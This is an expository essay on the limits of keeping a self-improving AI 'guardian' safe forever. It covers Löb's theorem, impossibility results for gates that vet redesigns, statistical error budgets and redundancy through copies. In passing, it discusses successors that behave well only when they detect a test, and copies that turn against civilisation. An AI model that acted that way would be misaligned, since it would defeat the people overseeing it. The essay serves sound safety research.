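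Weaver first considers letting a machine act on a sentence A if it can prove either A or that A is provable. That works for the assistant, but not if the machine has established only that "A is true or A is provable" and can't prove either part. Weaver's full solution adds the notion of "assertible". A sentence is assertible, roughly, if it has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. This restriction avoids the contradiction that Löb's theorem would otherwise produce.

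Within this system, the machine can prove that everything the system proves is assertible. If people let the machine act whenever it proves that a sentence is assertible, it can rely on an assistant with the same axioms. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. This seems a real advance over weakening the axioms at each step. But the machine still can't prove that assertible sentences are true. The people who let it act have to believe that the original axioms are true, and any claim about safety has to be translated into arithmetic first.

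*Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join a more recent project on tiling, asks when an agent that reasons with probabilities would choose to modify its successor. The project uses ideas from updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen in advance. A 2025 theorem by Abram Demski and colleagues shows that, under suitable assumptions, one such agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best alternative. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which describes the theorem, tries to relax some of those assumptions. It finds that the agent must explore its environment if it has to be optimal overall. Exploration would be a serious drawback for a guardian, because an unfamiliar action could cause an irreversible failure.

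The theorem also concerns what looks best to the agent, so tiling would preserve a mistaken goal as firmly as a right one.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested avoiding some of the difficulty by leaving the top level of the system fixed. The learning algorithm would never change, but what it learned could become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would have some desirable properties. A guardian that did this would never have to approve a new learning algorithm. But any weakness in the fixed part that learning couldn't remove would add a constant state risk, which rules out endless survival.

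### What no automatic gate can do

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent's trust in its own axioms. Other results concern gates, which accept or reject a proposed redesign. No gate can classify every possible program correctly.

Eubanks argues this from the example of Rule Zero, the ban on self-destruction. To be sure of never dropping the rule, a system would have to simulate every situation it might meet, every change it might make in response, and every change those changes might lead to. Eubanks compares this with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself.

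Eubanks also suggests that a "complexity tax" lowers every such system's chance of survival, and that this tax equals the probability that a randomly generated program halts. Nobody can compute this probability. It also seems the wrong one to use, because a guardian's designers can choose a program whose behaviour they understand instead of generating one at random.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more specific result about gates. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always give an answer. Ideally, it would accept every replacement with a higher score and reject all others.

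Moser and colleagues show that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They take a current program that scores 0 and construct a replacement that contains the gate and runs it on the replacement's own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

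The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some behaviours score higher than others. We can therefore replace "improvement" with "safety" by giving safe programs a score of 1 and unsafe ones a score of 0. The guardian can't have an automatic gate that accepts every replacement that is safer in this sense and rejects all others.

No gate can do even the easier task of finding one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one. The method that generates the list can refer to the gate and propose a program that is an improvement only if the gate doesn't choose it. Randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could calculate all the possible results and take the majority answer, which would make it the perfect gate that the first theorem rules out.

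Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an attacker to design a program that exploits it, but such a program still exists, and someone might learn to predict the gate from the proposals it accepts and rejects. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults people, because people aren't a computable procedure that always gives an answer. The theorems therefore don't rule out human oversight, but this doesn't show that people could judge a successor much more capable than themselves.

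### Successors designed to be checked

These theorems rule out a gate that never makes either kind of mistake. But a gate can have a false acceptance rate of zero, for instance by rejecting every redesign. The guardian would then have no step risk, but its state risk would stay at its present level forever. The guardian needs a gate that accepts no unsafe redesigns but accepts enough safe ones for it to keep improving.

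A guardian could check its successor's safety with a gate that accepts a redesign only with a valid proof. The best-known example is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Moser and colleagues show that for their score, any such gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. To establish that a replacement is better, the gate needs a proof that the current program scores 0, which may mean that the program runs forever. Sometimes this is true but can't be proved from the gate's axioms.

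A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still have infinitely many left to accept, as it would if it missed only the odd-numbered ones. The guardian in Example A needs only one good enough improvement each time. The theorem leaves open whether the guardian can keep finding improvements that are both large enough and provably safe. If provably safe improvements eventually ran out, it would face the usual choice between keeping a constant state risk and accepting redesigns without proof.

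Designers can make proof easier by choosing programs that are simple to analyse. The critic who favoured program verification described a method in which the designer divides all the situations the program might face into a finite number of groups, then lists every move it could make from one group to another. If no path on the list leads to a forbidden group, the program is safe. A computer can check this in full because the list is finite. The method may reject a safe program, because the list can include moves the program would never make, but it won't accept an unsafe one if the groups and the list are right.

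Eubanks also describes software tools that check whether programs will stop. He quotes Byron Cook, the leader of one such project, who hoped for a tool that would work 99.9% of the time on programs written by people. A 0.1% failure rate would be far too high if the failures were approvals of unsafe redesigns. But if the tool gave no answer in those cases, the guardian could reject the redesigns and try others.

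Moser and colleagues prove that a perfect gate is possible if it judges only what programs do within a fixed time and considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can run every candidate for the allowed time and choose one that scores higher than the current program. The earlier trick fails here because a candidate that ran the gate inside itself would run out of time before it could respond to the gate's decision. The limits can grow with each redesign if the gate can calculate them in advance.

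The guarantee then covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In a ten-task version of their construction, the first program solves every task correctly but none within the limit, so its measured score is 0. The next solves one task quickly, eight slowly and gets one wrong, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls from 10 to 9. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and gets five wrong. The gate accepted all five updates, which together raised the measured score from 0 to 5 and lowered the true score from 10 to 5.

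No program in this example tries to deceive the gate. A guardian could deteriorate in the same way if each version dealt with common emergencies faster but became worse at handling threats that develop over centuries. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit was long enough. But a guardian meant to last forever cannot test a successor's whole future, so it would need a proof about what happens beyond the limit.

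Today's self-improving AI systems don't rely on such proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems have abandoned the Gödel machine's guarantees in favour of statistical estimates, and that several judge changes by performance on outside benchmarks. One of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which doesn't use the proofs despite its name. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can determine whether a change is an improvement. Yudkowsky concedes that the 2013 paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is far from building a real chess computer but shows that you understand the game. His critics doubted that formal logic was a useful model of future AI, and one thought there might be billions of equally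 plausible models.

### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof shows only that a successor meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research plan from Yudkowsky's institute, points out that reliable designs are beneficial only if the resulting AI pursues desirable outcomes, which are difficult to specify. One participant in the forum debate wondered how anyone could verify that an AI's distant descendant would never run simulations that accidentally contained suffering minds. Proving this would require an exact definition of suffering that applied to computer programs.

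A proof also depends on a model of the machine that will run the program. A forum commenter worried that a random memory error could change an AI's goal even if its software was flawless. Designers can include such errors in the model and add protection against them, but the proof then relies on their estimate of how often errors occur and whether several can happen together. Yudkowsky also concedes that the kind of logic he and Herreshoff use fits a computer chip well but represents most real environments poorly.

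People can also make mistakes in the proofs themselves. A research assistant in cryptography, who supported Yudkowsky in the debate, recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to put it into practice. Computers can now check proofs line by line, which makes such errors much less likely. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem describes the right property.

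A guardian that meets new kinds of threats will have to revise its specification of what counts as safe. Each revision adds a new risk, because a proof that a successor meets the old specification is no evidence that the new specification is right. If the specification never changed, a mistake in it would be a single shared risk, like a false axiom. Suppose proofs removed every other source of step risk in Example B, reducing the total from one in a thousand per redesign to one in a million. The guardian's best chance of lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years would rise from 85% to about 99.98%, but its chance of lasting forever would still be zero.

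## Can tests screen out every dangerous redesign?

A guardian that can't prove a redesign safe has to judge it from evidence, such as the successor's performance in trials. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate that judges redesigns this way could let a system improve forever while keeping the total risk finite.

The gate's false acceptance rate on proposal n, δₙ, is the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is unsafe. Its true positive rate, TPRₙ, is the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants the false acceptance rates to have a finite sum, so that the system has a chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the true positive rates to have an infinite sum, so that it never stops accepting safe ones. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but the guardian in Example A needs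 both because it never stops redesigning itself.

### Why a stricter gate accepts fewer safe changes

Suppose the gate gives every proposal a score based on whatever it can measure. Safe proposals tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so unsafe proposals sometimes get the same scores as safe ones. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among safe proposals than among unsafe ones. The gate accepts every proposal whose score falls in some set A. Scrivens's bound then takes three steps:

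1. TPR is the share of safe proposals with scores in A. It equals the average of L × 1_A over the unsafe proposals, where 1_A is 1 for scores in A and 0 for all others.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, says that for any α above 1 this is at most (average of L^α)^(1/α) × (average of 1_A)^(1−1/α).
3. The average of 1_A over unsafe proposals is δ. Write C for the first factor, which doesn't depend on how strict the gate is, and β for 1 − 1/α. Then

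TPR ≤ C × δ^β.

For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. If α is 2, then C is about 1.65 and β is one half. A gate that accepts one unsafe proposal in 10,000 can therefore accept at most 1.65% of the safe ones. The best such gate actually accepts about 0.33%.

Now let the false acceptance rate fall like a power of n, so that δₙ = c/n^p with p above 1. The bound becomes

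TPRₙ ≤ C × c^β / n^(pβ),

and these numbers have a finite sum if pβ is above 1. That only requires choosing α above p/(p − 1), provided C is finite for that α, as it always is for bell curves. So if the false acceptance rate falls this way, the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite.

The number of safe redesigns a gate accepts can also be very small. A risk of 1%/n² gave an earlier guardian a 98.4% chance of lasting forever. If a gate's false acceptance rate followed that schedule, and the average scores of safe and dangerous redesigns were one standard deviation apart, the gate would most likely never accept anything, even if every proposal were safe. It would accept only about 0.25 redesigns on average over an endless future.

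The theorem has an exception, which Scrivens acknowledges. If δₙ falls like 1/(n × (ln n)²), its sum is barely finite, and the bounds on TPRₙ no longer have a finite sum. With bell curves, the best gate then meets both demands, because its true positive rate exceeds its false acceptance rate by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln n, which makes the sum of the true positive rates infinite. So imperfect tests don't strictly rule out endless safe improvement, though Scrivens replies that progress on such a schedule would be extremely slow.

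### How much a finite risk budget buys

To measure how slow, Scrivens considers N proposals and a risk budget B, which is the sum of their false acceptance rates. The best plan is to spread the budget evenly, because each increase in a gate's tolerance of risk gains less than the one before. The gate can then accept at most

N × TPR(B/N)

safe changes on average, where TPR(B/N) is the best true positive rate at that level of strictness. With a budget of 1 and scores one standard deviation apart, this comes to about 9 acceptances from 100 proposals, 33 from 10,000 and 87 from a million. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones.

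The figure of 87 is optimistic. If every proposal were unsafe, a gate with a budget of 1 would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one, which is too high for any guardian. A more reasonable budget of 0.01 allows only about 2 acceptances from a million proposals. The separation of one standard deviation is also optimistic, since Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in simulated robots. At 0.09, even a budget of 1 allows only about 1.6 acceptances.

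However, a guardian may not need many redesigns. The one in Example A carries out 24 in its first billion years. With a budget of 0.01, a gate with a separation of 2 could accept that many out of about 6,000 safe proposals. A gate with a separation of 1 would need about 100 trillion safe proposals, or 100,000 a year, which a very capable AI might manage. With a separation of 0.09, the number needed would have over 1,600 digits. Over a finite period, the gate's ability to tell safe proposals from unsafe ones therefore matters far more than the ceiling.

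### A verifier that accepts only small changes

Scrivens's verifier starts from a design known to be safe by some margin. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed list of journeys. Suppose also that moving the controller's parameters by a distance d never shifts the robot's path by more than L × d, where L is now a Lipschitz constant. Any change smaller than m/L then leaves the robot clear of every obstacle on those journeys. The verifier accepts these changes and rejects all others, so its false acceptance rate is zero if m and L are correct.

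The verifier also sorts proposals into accepted and rejected, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe design lies within the radius, so safe and unsafe proposals don't overlap there. A classifier that scored proposals by their distance from the original design could do equally well. Scrivens concludes that gates should rely on verification instead of classification, but the mathematics supports a slightly different conclusion, which is that the limit doesn't apply to a gate with information that completely rules out danger for some proposals.

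Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters added. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the radius were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. The verifier's true positive rate was 35%.

This is weak evidence of a zero false acceptance rate. Fifty successes could occur even with a failure rate of several per cent, and L was an estimate. Scrivens measured how perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for safety. But L has to cover the most dangerous direction, and 100 random directions in a space of 147,456 dimensions are unlikely to come close to it. Scrivens accepts that the zero rate depends on the estimate being high enough.

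### What the robot experiments found

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared the two kinds of gate on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of random changes to a safe controller left it safe. Scrivens tried eighteen classifiers, including a deep network that labelled all its training examples correctly. One, retrained every 50 steps, ended up rejecting every change, and the others kept accepting unsafe ones.

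The results were similar on a simulated arm, swimmer and runner. On the runner, all five classifiers accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones. In another test, on artificial data with a separation of 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes but also 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens ran these classifiers at their ordinary thresholds and didn't make them stricter over time. So the experiments show how hard it was to tell safe changes from unsafe ones, but the conclusion about endless improvement depends on the theorem.

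The verifier correctly accepted all 500 changes it checked on the 240-parameter network. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. At the classifiers' scale, the verifier would accept fewer than one change in a million, because a typical change there is about 21 times as large as the verifier's radius. Counting acceptances gives a tiny adjustment the same weight as a major redesign. A guardian could accept changes forever inside one small region and gain almost nothing after the first few. When Scrivens searched for the best controller inside such a region, performance improved by about 3%.

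Larger networks make safety harder to prove. The radius Scrivens could prove safe fell from 0.009 for a network with 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

To go further, a system can move to the best design within the radius, check it in full and calculate a new radius around it. Ten rounds of this improved the 240-parameter controller's performance by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, its safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On the simulated arm, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the design almost stopped changing. In one of five repeats of that experiment, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, which means that at least some of its margins or Lipschitz constants were wrong.

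Scrivens then applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of training. The verifier approved 158 steps by distance alone, and the other 42 led to full safety checks with ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every check and ended 234 times the original radius from its starting point. In a second run, with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and its final version didn't count as safe.

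Scrivens points out that the distance test worked much the same in both runs, approving 79% of steps in one and 75.5% in the other. That is not reassuring for a guardian, because if the full check wrongly passes a design, the verifier then approves everything near it. Each full check therefore adds its own step risk, which the verifier's figure of zero doesn't include.

Even with perfect checks, the guarantee covers only the listed scenarios, and a guardian would also have to survive threats that nobody had listed. There is also no useful measure of distance between the old design and a successor with a new architecture, because the two have different parameters. The verifier therefore can't be used to assess architectural changes, which Turchin expects to bring most of the gains.

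### How often the proposals are unsafe

The risk depends on how often proposals are unsafe as well as on the false acceptance rate δₙ. If a fraction qₙ of proposals are unsafe at stage n, the chance of proposing and accepting an unsafe change is qₙ × δₙ. The guardian needs these products to have a finite sum, which can happen even if δₙ never falls. Suppose the gate always accepts half of the safe proposals and 1% of the unsafe ones, while the share of unsafe proposals at stage n is 1/n². The products then add up to about 0.0164, and the gate accepts infinitely many improvements.

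Scrivens's two demands are therefore stricter than a guardian needs if its proposals keep getting safer. But the system that writes the proposals may be the one whose judgement is in doubt, and if its aims have shifted, the share of unsafe proposals could rise without anyone noticing.

The share of proposals that are unsafe matters most when the gate is poor. Suppose half of all proposals are unsafe and the gate is strict enough to accept only one in 10,000 of the unsafe ones. With a separation of 3.7 standard deviations, about 0.02% of the redesigns it accepts are unsafe. With a separation of 1, the figure is 3%. With a separation of 0.09, it is 41%, not far below the original half, so strictness helps very little even though the gate rejects nearly every proposal.

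### How much better the gate would have to become

Scrivens's main theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes stay equally hard to tell apart. A version for changing conditions lets the difficulty vary, but only within a fixed limit. If the gate's ability to tell them apart can grow without limit, neither version applies.

If the scores follow bell curves, the separation the gate needs is easy to calculate. For the gate to accept half of the safe proposals, its threshold must be their average score. The separation must then be large enough that only a fraction δ of unsafe proposals score above that threshold. The last column shows how many independent tests, each with a separation of 0.09, would together provide this separation.

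| False acceptance rate | Separation needed, in standard deviations | Independent tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.6 | 3,900 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.0 | 6,100 |

The required separation grows without limit, but very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln(1/δ)). If the guardian in Example A relied only on its gate for safety, it would need a separation of about 5.6 by redesign 20 and 11.9 by redesign 100. Combining k independent tests multiplies their separation by √k, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. This is the most hopeful result for testing, since a guardian that kept improving its tests forever, even at a modest rate, could satisfy both of Scrivens's demands.

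It is hard to make the errors of different tests independent. If those errors had a correlation of just 1%, no number of tests with a separation of 0.09 could raise the combined separation above 0.9, because the tests would share a small blind spot that averaging could not remove. A successor that behaved well only when it detected a test could make that blind spot much larger.

The figure of 7 standard deviations assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If extreme scores were more common, as in a distribution with exponential tails, a false acceptance rate of one in a trillion would require a separation of about 19 standard deviations. Setting the threshold correctly would also require knowing how the most deceptive one-in-a-trillion unsafe designs score. Scrivens calculates that if a gate has to learn from labelled examples, a false acceptance rate that falls like 1/n² requires a number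 of examples that grows like n⁴. By proposal 100, the gate would need about 100 million times as many examples as at the start.

### Spending an error budget over a lifetime

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and limit the chance that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. If that lifetime limit is E, test number k may have an error rate of at most E/[k(k + 1)]. With a limit of 5%, that allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Over an endless series of tests, these maximum rates add up to 5%, so the chance of any error is at most 5% even if the tests depend on one another, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it.

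This schedule falls like 1/k², so a gate with a fixed separation could accept only finitely many changes under it. The statistical machine can avoid that limit by collecting more evidence for each successive test. Suppose a change raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the machine should accept it at least half of the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 1,500 paired comparisons between the old and new systems are enough for the first test, and about 8,100 are enough for the millionth. The millionth test therefore needs only about five times as much evidence as the first, although it is 500 billion times as strict.

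Improvements also become harder to detect. A score with a maximum of 1 can't keep rising by 0.1, so an endless series of improvements must include ever smaller ones, and detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as much evidence. This problem would be severe for a guardian whose failures are already rare.

If each test's evidence is limited, lifetime budgets quickly become restrictive. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 was 29% at a fixed error rate of 5%. Under the lifetime budget, it was below 5% by the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if one test's evidence can never favour an improvement by more than a fixed factor, the total number of acceptances is finite, even when error rates fall slowly. But with 512 yes-or-no observations per test, the limit is more than 10¹⁵² acceptances,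 so it matters for endless survival but has no practical effect on shorter plans.

The extra caution required more testing in one experiment and blocked many beneficial changes in another. In the first, a program chose among settings for calculating 36 integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted changes after only a brief screening, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change. With the lifetime budget, none did, and the final success rate was slightly higher, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test on each change also kept out every harmful change, with fewer comparisons than the lifetime budget. In the second experiment, a harder simulation, the system accepted about a quarter as many beneficial changes under the lifetime budget as under the ordinary tests, and ended up with about a quarter of the gain.

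Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate accepted the first proposed version, which was correct about 12 percentage points more often than the original in 25,000 comparisons. It rejected the second, which had looked slightly better in development but showed no gain in the comparisons. These two decisions are far too few to test a lifetime guarantee.

These tests show that a change raises an average score on a chosen evaluation. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they don't limit catastrophic losses. For a guardian, this is the most serious limitation, because a successor could raise the average while becoming more likely to fail in a rare emergency that matters more than all the other cases.

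Some researchers find lifetime budgets too cautious. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse, instead of the chance that any are. On question-answering and programming tasks, their method reduced the share of accepted updates that made the system worse to 2.78%, from 45.59% when every higher-scoring update was accepted. It also ended with better scores than stricter statistical gates. This approach is reasonable for an AI system whose mistakes people can reverse. It wouldn't work for a guardian, because a fixed share of an endless series of redesigns is an infinite number of bad ones. If 2.78% of accepted redesigns were fatal, the guardian in Example A would have only about an even chance of surviving its first 24.

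### Outgrowing the evidence

A self-improving system can also become so flexible that its successes stop being informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors could label in every possible way. A system that separates points on a line with a polynomial of degree 3 can produce any labelling of four points. If it raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, it can eventually fit any data, and a perfect fit to past cases is then no evidence of how it will do on new ones.

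Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn from a finite amount of data if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because an endless series of families with finite VC dimension can combine into one whose VC dimension is infinite.

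One proposed gate accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by more than the possible measurement error plus a fixed margin, and it must belong to a family whose flexibility has a limit set in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least the margin.

That guarantee also caps the number of changes. If a system starts with a 20% error rate, the best rate possible within the limit on flexibility is 5%, and the margin is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes. To accept more, the system needs a smaller margin or a higher limit, either of which requires more data. If the limit rises with the amount of data, each amount has a separate guarantee, and no single guarantee covers the whole future.

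A system that loses the guarantee can still learn, and Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case theory predicts. But the theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as old ones. A guardian facing new kinds of threats can't count on that, even if its flexibility is limited.

### Who improves the gate

All of these guarantees require the gate to be protected in some way. Wu and colleagues don't let the system rewrite its evaluator or its record of how much of its budget it has used. Wang and colleagues say that the gate must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit on flexibility, since a system seeking higher scores might otherwise weaken the rule that restrains it. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gate.

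*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a lifetime error budget with a fixed language model. The system can alter only the instructions and tools around the model, and it can decline to change anything if the evidence is too weak. Sengupta conjectures, but does not prove, that the statistical guarantees still hold once a system influences the data and the evaluator used to judge it. The experiments on software tasks don't settle this, because Sengupta left out the gate for such changes to save time.

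A fixed gate is easier to protect, but it can't get better at separating safe redesigns from unsafe ones, as endless improvement requires. If the share of unsafe proposals doesn't fall fast enough by itself, the guardian has to improve its gate as well. Each new gate is a redesign with its own step risk, and a bad one could raise the risk of every later redesign.

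## What backup copies and redundancy can do

A guardian could also become safer without changing its design, by keeping backup copies of itself. If one copy fails, a surviving copy replaces it, so the guardian fails only if every copy fails before a replacement is ready. Its risk of failure can fall this way without it becoming more intelligent or needing a gate to judge cleverer successors.

Two independent copies, each with a 1% risk per century, have one chance in 10,000 of both failing in the same century. Three have one chance in a million. But any fixed number of copies leaves a constant risk per century, so the number has to keep growing for the guardian to have a chance of surviving forever. Sandberg and Armstrong show that it can grow very slowly.

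### How many copies are enough

Let μ be the chance that a given copy fails in one century, and N(t) the number of copies in century t. Suppose the copies fail independently and the survivors replace every lost copy before the next century. The chance of losing them all in century t is then μ^N(t), and the guardian has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum

μ^N(1) + μ^N(2) + μ^N(3) + …

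is finite.

Adding one copy per century is more than enough to give a chance of surviving forever. In Eubanks's example, someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year, and rebuilds any that fail. The risk of losing everything halves each year, so the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, the same as the earlier guardian whose risk started at 50% and halved each century.

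Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth is enough. Suppose the guardian adds one copy each time its age multiplies by some number a, so that it has N(t) = log_a t copies at age t.

1. The risk in century t is μ^(log_a t), which equals t^(log_a μ), because both have the same logarithm.
2. Powers of t have a finite sum only if the exponent is below −1.
3. The guardian therefore needs log_a μ to be below −1, which means that a must be less than 1/μ.

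If μ is 0.01, any a between 1 and 100 works. With a = 10, the risk in century t is 1/t², and the guardian needs six copies after a million centuries and twelve after a trillion. With a = 1,000, it would have four copies after a trillion centuries and would be certain to fail eventually. There is no slowest schedule that works, since the guardian can always delay adding one copy for a while and still keep the total risk finite.

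The formula gives poor protection at the start. Rounded down to whole copies, it gives the guardian only one copy until century 100, which leaves about a 33% chance of lasting forever. Adding two copies at every stage would raise that chance to 99.99%.

Copying is even more effective when each copy's own risk is falling. A single guardian with a 1%/n chance of failing in century n is certain to fail eventually, but Sandberg and Armstrong point out that one extra copy is enough to change that. The chance that both copies fail in century n is 0.01%/n², so the pair has a 99.98% chance of never failing.

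Fast repair helps too. If two copies each have a constant 1% risk of failure per century, and they replace each other yearly instead of once a century, the risk of losing both falls from one in 10,000 per century to about one in a million, which is as good as adding a third copy.

### When copies fail together

These results assume that copies fail independently, which is hard to achieve. Copies around the same unstable star could be destroyed together, and a large collection of copies might attract attackers. Sandberg and Armstrong therefore ask how many copies with partly correlated failures would give the same protection as N independent ones.

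In a toy example, a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate and the rest are independent. The linked copies count as one, so the chance of losing all M copies is μ^(1 + (1 − r)M), where μ is the chance of losing one. If half are linked, ten copies protect as well as six independent ones. If nine-tenths are linked, the same protection takes fifty. The number of copies still has to grow only logarithmically. If it took N² correlated copies to match N independent ones, the number needed would grow as the square of a logarithm, which is still very slow.

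The repair system can also fail. It might not notice that a copy has been lost, or it might install a faulty replacement. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent repair systems, increasing their number logarithmically, and adding a higher system to replace the faulty ones. Together these would form a tree that slowly grows taller. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode failures to be the main danger in practice, and once they are, expanding the tree brings no further benefit.

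Suppose that each century there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single event, such as a giant comet impact, destroys every copy, and that each copy also has an independent 1% risk of being destroyed.

| Copies | Total risk per century | Chance of lasting a million centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 2 in a million | 14% |
| 4 | 1.01 in a million | 36% |
| 12 | 1 in a million | 37% |
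| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 37% |

The fourth copy is well worth having, but the next 996 together add less than one percentage point. Further improvement requires continually reducing the common-mode risk, which is the risk that a single cause makes every copy fail.

People who store digital data already face this problem. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article on long-term storage, explains that copies on identical systems protect data much less than copies on different ones, because one software bug can damage every copy. Different systems cost more to buy and run. Researchers examined the full range of methods used for RAID, which spreads data across several disks so that it survives the loss of one, and found that every method had flaws that could lose data. In a test at the physics laboratory CERN, about one part in a billion of the data became permanently corrupted within six months, although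 most of the stores used RAID.

The same article shows how hard it is to test for such small risks. For a system to have an even chance of keeping every bit of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a century, each bit would need a half-life of about 60 million times the age of the universe. Someone who filled a thousand such systems and waited a year would expect only about five errors, too few to be confident that the systems were good enough. The test would also cover only random errors, so it would reveal little about rare events that damage every copy.

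### Being many and being smart

Eubanks contrasts two ways to survive, being many and being smart. Living things mostly rely on being many. They make varied copies of themselves, and some survive whatever happens. A lone individual or a tightly unified civilisation has to be smart enough to predict and avoid every fatal threat.

The lone creature in Eubanks's odd-even example dies on turn 999. A varied population would include some members that happened to skip that turn. They would survive and multiply until the next die-off on turn 2,997, without understanding the rule. Eubanks considers large numbers the more robust strategy, provided that the survival of any copy counts as success. Copies can't save an original oil painting, because the original itself has to survive.

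An AI system is easy to copy exactly, but exact copies share the same weaknesses. A million identical guardians that had learned only the odd-even rule would all die on turn 999. Keeping them on different continents would protect them from earthquakes, but a million copies would be little safer than one against a mistake in their reasoning, a flaw in their aims or an attack that worked on one of them.

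The guardian could make its copies different, for instance by training them on different data or giving them different architectures. But a copy that thinks differently may also have different aims, and the main reason to trust an exact copy is that it starts with the same aims. Eubanks describes the same difficulty with space probes that build copies of themselves. Copies that can vary may evolve and come back to compete with the civilisation that sent them, but without variation they won't adapt to unexpected conditions. Eubanks suggests there may be no "sweet spot" between the two.

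Extra copies can make a guardian more dangerous, because civilisation may not be safe if even one powerful copy turns against it. This differs from backing up data, where one surviving copy is enough. If twelve copies each had an independent 1% chance of turning against civilisation, and any one of them could succeed, the total risk would be about 11%.

Voting reduces this risk. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. This works only if no copy can act alone and the copies' errors are independent. Voting can't correct a mistake that all five share, and copies that communicate may pick up misbehaviour from one another.

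Copies work best against accidents that strike one place at a time. A guardian might both keep exact copies in many places and use a few different designs to check decisions. The different designs would need the power to block dangerous actions but not to take them, although blocking a necessary action can also be dangerous.

### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

Redundancy has its strongest theoretical support in computer hardware. Suppose a component gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If three independent components do the same job and a perfect device takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.03%. A second vote, among three such groups, lowers it to about one in 4 million. A third level of voting, with 27 of the same components in total, lowers it to about one in 5 trillion.

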